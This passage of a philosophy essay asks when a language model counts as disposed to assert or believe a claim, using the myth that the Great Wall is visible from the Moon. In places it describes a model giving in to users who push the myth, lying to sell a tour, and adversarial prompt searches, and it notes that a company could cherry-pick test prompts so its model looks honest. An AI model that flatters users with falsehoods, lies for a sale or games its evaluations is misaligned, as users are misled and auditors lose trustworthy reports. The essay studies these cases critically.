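Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. A woman might be lively among friends and silent at work. Once we know how she behaves in both places, there seems to be no further fact about whether she is really an extravert. On his view, we attribute a belief when its characteristic dispositions are robustly present and deny it when they are robustly absent. When the dispositions are mixed, people's intuitions differ, or people treat the case as in between.

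A model that tells neutral users the truth about the Wall but often gives in to believers looks like such a case. We can describe the pattern completely without giving a verdict. Schwitzgebel expects no sharp criterion for where a model's beliefs* end and what he calls "wobbly responding" begins.

He also distinguishes between excused and unexcused missing behaviour. If a paralysed person has all the thoughts and feelings that go with a belief, we still attribute the belief. If someone feels confident of a claim but for no reason has no inclination to assert it or act on it, we don't know whether to attribute the belief. An operator's ban on discussing astronomy seems to excuse a model's silence about the Wall. It is harder to say whether a user's insistence excuses a false answer. We might excuse a model that humours customers as a shop assistant, but hardly one that is used as an encyclopedia.

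One could define in-between cases more precisely by saying that a model has a disposition if it passes on every reasonable set of prompts, lacks it if it fails on every one, and is otherwise in between. With the original Great Wall figures and a threshold of 0.9, the model passes on the default format and the rewordings but fails on user traffic, so it is in between. If worst-case prompts also formed a reasonable set, almost every claim would be in between for almost every model, because testers can usually find some prompt that gets the result they want. This definition therefore still requires deciding which sets of prompts are reasonable, but only roughly, and it doesn't require exact weights.

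A museum deciding whether to install a chatbot needs to know how often the chatbot will mislead visitors and how much that matters. It can't settle for "in between" as an answer, but it doesn't need a verdict on the disposition either.

### Same weights, different users

Treating user traffic as the reference has a strange consequence. Keep the proportions within each group as they were, with one neutral question for every two rewordings and three prompts that assume the myth for every one that disputes the answer. Then vary the second group's share of the traffic:

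Assertion rate = 0.953 − 0.378 × share of prompts that assume the myth or dispute the answer

| Share assuming the myth or disputing the answer | Assertion rate | Disposed to assert p? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.953 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.934 | Yes |
| 14% | 0.900 | Yes |
| 15% | 0.897 | No |
| 40% | 0.802 | No |

The model stops counting as disposed to assert p when more than about 14% of the prompts assume the myth or dispute the answer. (The cutoff would be below 1% with a threshold of 0.95, and just above 40% with a threshold of 0.8.) Suppose a museum and a conspiracy theorists' forum install identical copies of the model. Such prompts make up 5% of the total at the museum and 40% at the forum. The museum's copy is then disposed to assert p and the forum's copy isn't, even though both are equally likely to give any particular reply to any particular prompt.

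Lewis would reject this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that exact intrinsic duplicates have the same dispositions if they are subject to the same laws of nature. Many philosophers agree. If they are right, traffic can't determine what a model is disposed to assert, because traffic is not part of the model.

Sydney Shoemaker's front-door key is an apparent counterexample to Lewis's thesis that dispositions are intrinsic. The key is disposed to open his door, but it would lose that disposition if he changed the lock, even though the key itself stayed the same. Lewis's supporters can reply that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition whatever happens to the door. Jennifer McKitrick argues that this reply fails and that many dispositions are extrinsic, including weight, vulnerability, visibility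 and recognisability. A church becomes less visible when somebody builds a tower in front of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats Lewis's thesis as false.

Lewis's treatment of masks is also a problem for the thesis. He suggests that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, so he can deny that it is disposed to break when struck. But an unpacked duplicate clearly is disposed to break when struck, so the two glasses would have different dispositions even though they are intrinsically alike.

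One way to keep both sides' insights is to compare the two rates to mass and weight. An astronaut weighs less on the Moon but has the same mass. The rate at which a model asserts p on a published list of prompts is like mass, since every copy of the model has the same rate. The rate in current traffic is like weight because it depends on where the model is used, so anyone who reports it should name the place. The argument therefore doesn't rule out using traffic as a reference, only presenting a traffic figure as a fact about the model's parameters alone.

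The appeal to function does worse on the same test. Suppose two companies happened to arrive at the same weights, one by rewarding true answers and the other by rewarding agreement with the user. Their models would have different functions, so different prompts would be normal for each, and one might count as disposed to assert p while the other didn't. Here the users could be the same too, so the difference in disposition would make no difference to any reply. Schwitzgebel holds that believers' causal history is irrelevant as long as they have the right dispositions. History may still determine what a model is for, but two models that would answer every prompt alike should not differ in what they are disposed to assert.

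Purposes pass this test if we state the view carefully. The model keeps both dispositions when the security reviewer takes over from the teacher, and the two people are simply interested in different ones.

### Conditions in which nothing goes wrong

Suppose someone defines normal prompts as those to which the model replies truthfully. If a model repeats the myth whenever users ask about the Wall, and gets it right only when they paste in NASA's page, then only the prompts containing that page would be normal. Its hundreds of false answers wouldn't count, and we would have to say that it is disposed to assert the truth. Under this definition, no model could be disposed to assert a falsehood, and none could count as mistaken or dishonest, because both require a false answer to a normal prompt.

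Saul Kripke raised a related objection in 1982 to the idea that what people mean by "plus" depends on the answers they are disposed to give. People are disposed to make mistakes in long sums, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If their dispositions determined what they meant, these mistakes would be correct answers for some odd function that resembles addition. Kripke argued that we can't solve this problem by considering only ideal conditions, in which people make no slips, because we can't identify a slip unless we already know that the person means addition.

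Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that the ideal conditions can't be specified in neutral terms. What people conclude from evidence depends on their other beliefs, and there is no limit to the beliefs that could lead them astray. A list of conditions that excluded all of these beliefs would have to mention what people believe and mean, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

The circularity matters less here than it did for them, because they wanted a theory of meaning and we are only choosing prompts. But defining the prompts in terms of truth still decides the result before anyone tests the model. We can avoid this by describing the prompts without reference to whether the replies are correct. MASK does so, because its neutral questions are neutral whether the model answers them truly or falsely. A model that sincerely repeats the myth in reply to all of them counts as mistaken,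 and one that denies it in reply to them but asserts it to sell a tour counts as lying.

Interpretationism might seem to have a mild form of the same problem. Herrmann and Levinstein connect their accuracy requirement to Davidson's principle of charity, according to which we can't make sense of people unless we assume that most of their beliefs are true. The problem would return if we chose prompts to make a model's answers as true as possible. But charity applies only to the right sort of question. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein would establish a method on settled facts and then use it to look for systematic errors elsewhere.

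Lewis's version of charity allows for error more directly. We should attribute to others the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training. The myth about the Wall is such a mistake for a model trained on many lists of amazing facts. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to require accuracy, mainly because it is much easier to test whether a belief is true than whether it is reasonable.

The myth is also a useful test question because the popular answer about the Wall's visibility has often been false. They point out that on well-settled facts, "true" usually coincides with other properties, such as "widely believed". A method that seems to detect truth might therefore be detecting popularity.

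Choosing prompts to suit a purpose requires a safeguard, because a company that wants its model to look honest could pick prompts that always draw true answers and say that they suit its purpose. This is harder to do if the company has to publish its prompts before it sees any replies.

### Who needs which figure?

If there is no single right set of prompts, different people can need different numbers from the same tests. The original Great Wall figures give only the probability that the model asserts p, so we also need to know what it does the rest of the time. Suppose that when a user disputes the answer, the model asserts p in 50% of replies, endorses the myth in 30% and avoids the question in 20%. Suppose also that when given the worst prompt found, it asserts p in 2% of replies and endorses the myth in 95%.

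| Who is asking | What they want to know | Figure they need |
|---|---|---|
| A user with an open question | Will it tell me the truth? | 0.98, or 0.94 for a reworded question |
| A user who assumes the myth | Will it correct me? | 0.60 |
| An auditor of honesty | Does it say under pressure what it otherwise denies? | 0.98 for p when neutral, with 0.30 for the myth under pressure |
| A security reviewer | Can someone make it endorse the myth, and how easily? | 0.95 for the myth, with the effort the search took |

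The auditor needs more than one figure, because dishonesty involves a conflict between two answers. If the model endorsed the myth in 30% of its replies both to neutral questions and under pressure, that would suggest confusion rather than lying. A better audit would also use pressure that gives the model a reason to lie, such as having a tour to sell, because a user's objection could change what the model believes.

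The security reviewer needs to know the effort it took to find a prompt as well as the rate, because a prompt that anyone could type by accident is a different problem from one that a program found after a million attempts. None of these people needs the traffic figure of 0.802. It would interest someone who wants to know how often the chatbot spreads the truth about the Wall, such as a public broadcaster considering a campaign against the myth.

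### Asserting and believing

An auditor who calls a model's false statement a lie makes a claim about the model's beliefs as well as its assertions. The two can differ, because an operator's ban can stop a model from asserting something it believes*, and a sales script can make it assert something it doesn't believe*.

Moore's paradox depends on the connection between assertion and belief. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested whether models find the paradoxical sentence odd. They also asked 12 models to rate how likely a woman called Robin was to say various things in 12 situations. One situation is like that of a visitor to a glass skywalk who has seen good evidence that it is safe but can't believe it. If assertion requires only evidence, she can sensibly say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." If it requires belief, she should say that it isn't safe. Nearly all the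 models treated the second kind of statement as something Robin might say, so they mostly expected people to assert what they believe, even against their own evidence.

Zheng and colleagues then asked the reverse question, which situations Robin might be in if she had said the paradoxical sentence. A model with a consistent picture of speakers should choose only the situations in which it had expected her to say it, but most models didn't. They did worse when they reasoned first, with the four model families accepting between 27% and 58% of the situations they had earlier ruled out. In their reasoning, the models often just cited the rule that a sincere assertion implies belief. Claude Haiku 5.5 cited it every time for the skywalk case, and in about half of its answers it used the rule to reject the sentence, even though the sentence made sense in that situation.

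The models therefore treat assertion as committing a speaker to belief, but they don't apply this rule consistently when they predict what a speaker will say. This is a reason not to assume that their own assertions follow it. The evidence is indirect because all the questions were about Robin. Commercial models larger than Haiku may also do better.

To find out whether a model believes what it asserts, we need more than its answers to one kind of question. Friedman and Duede suggest that a model might only accept a claim, in Michael Bratman's sense. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can tell the two apart,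 because both would influence what a model writes on many subjects.

Prompts could separate belief from acceptance by changing one thing at a time. If a model stops denying the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon when a sale depends on it, with no new evidence, its denial was probably closer to acceptance. If it keeps denying the myth when the stakes change but would revise its answer after reading a credible astronaut's report, its denial looks more like belief. Under Schwitzgebel's conditions, a believer also draws the obvious consequences. A model would fail to do so if it told every user that the Wall is not visible from the Moon but scheduled an evening for looking at it when asked to plan a holiday there.
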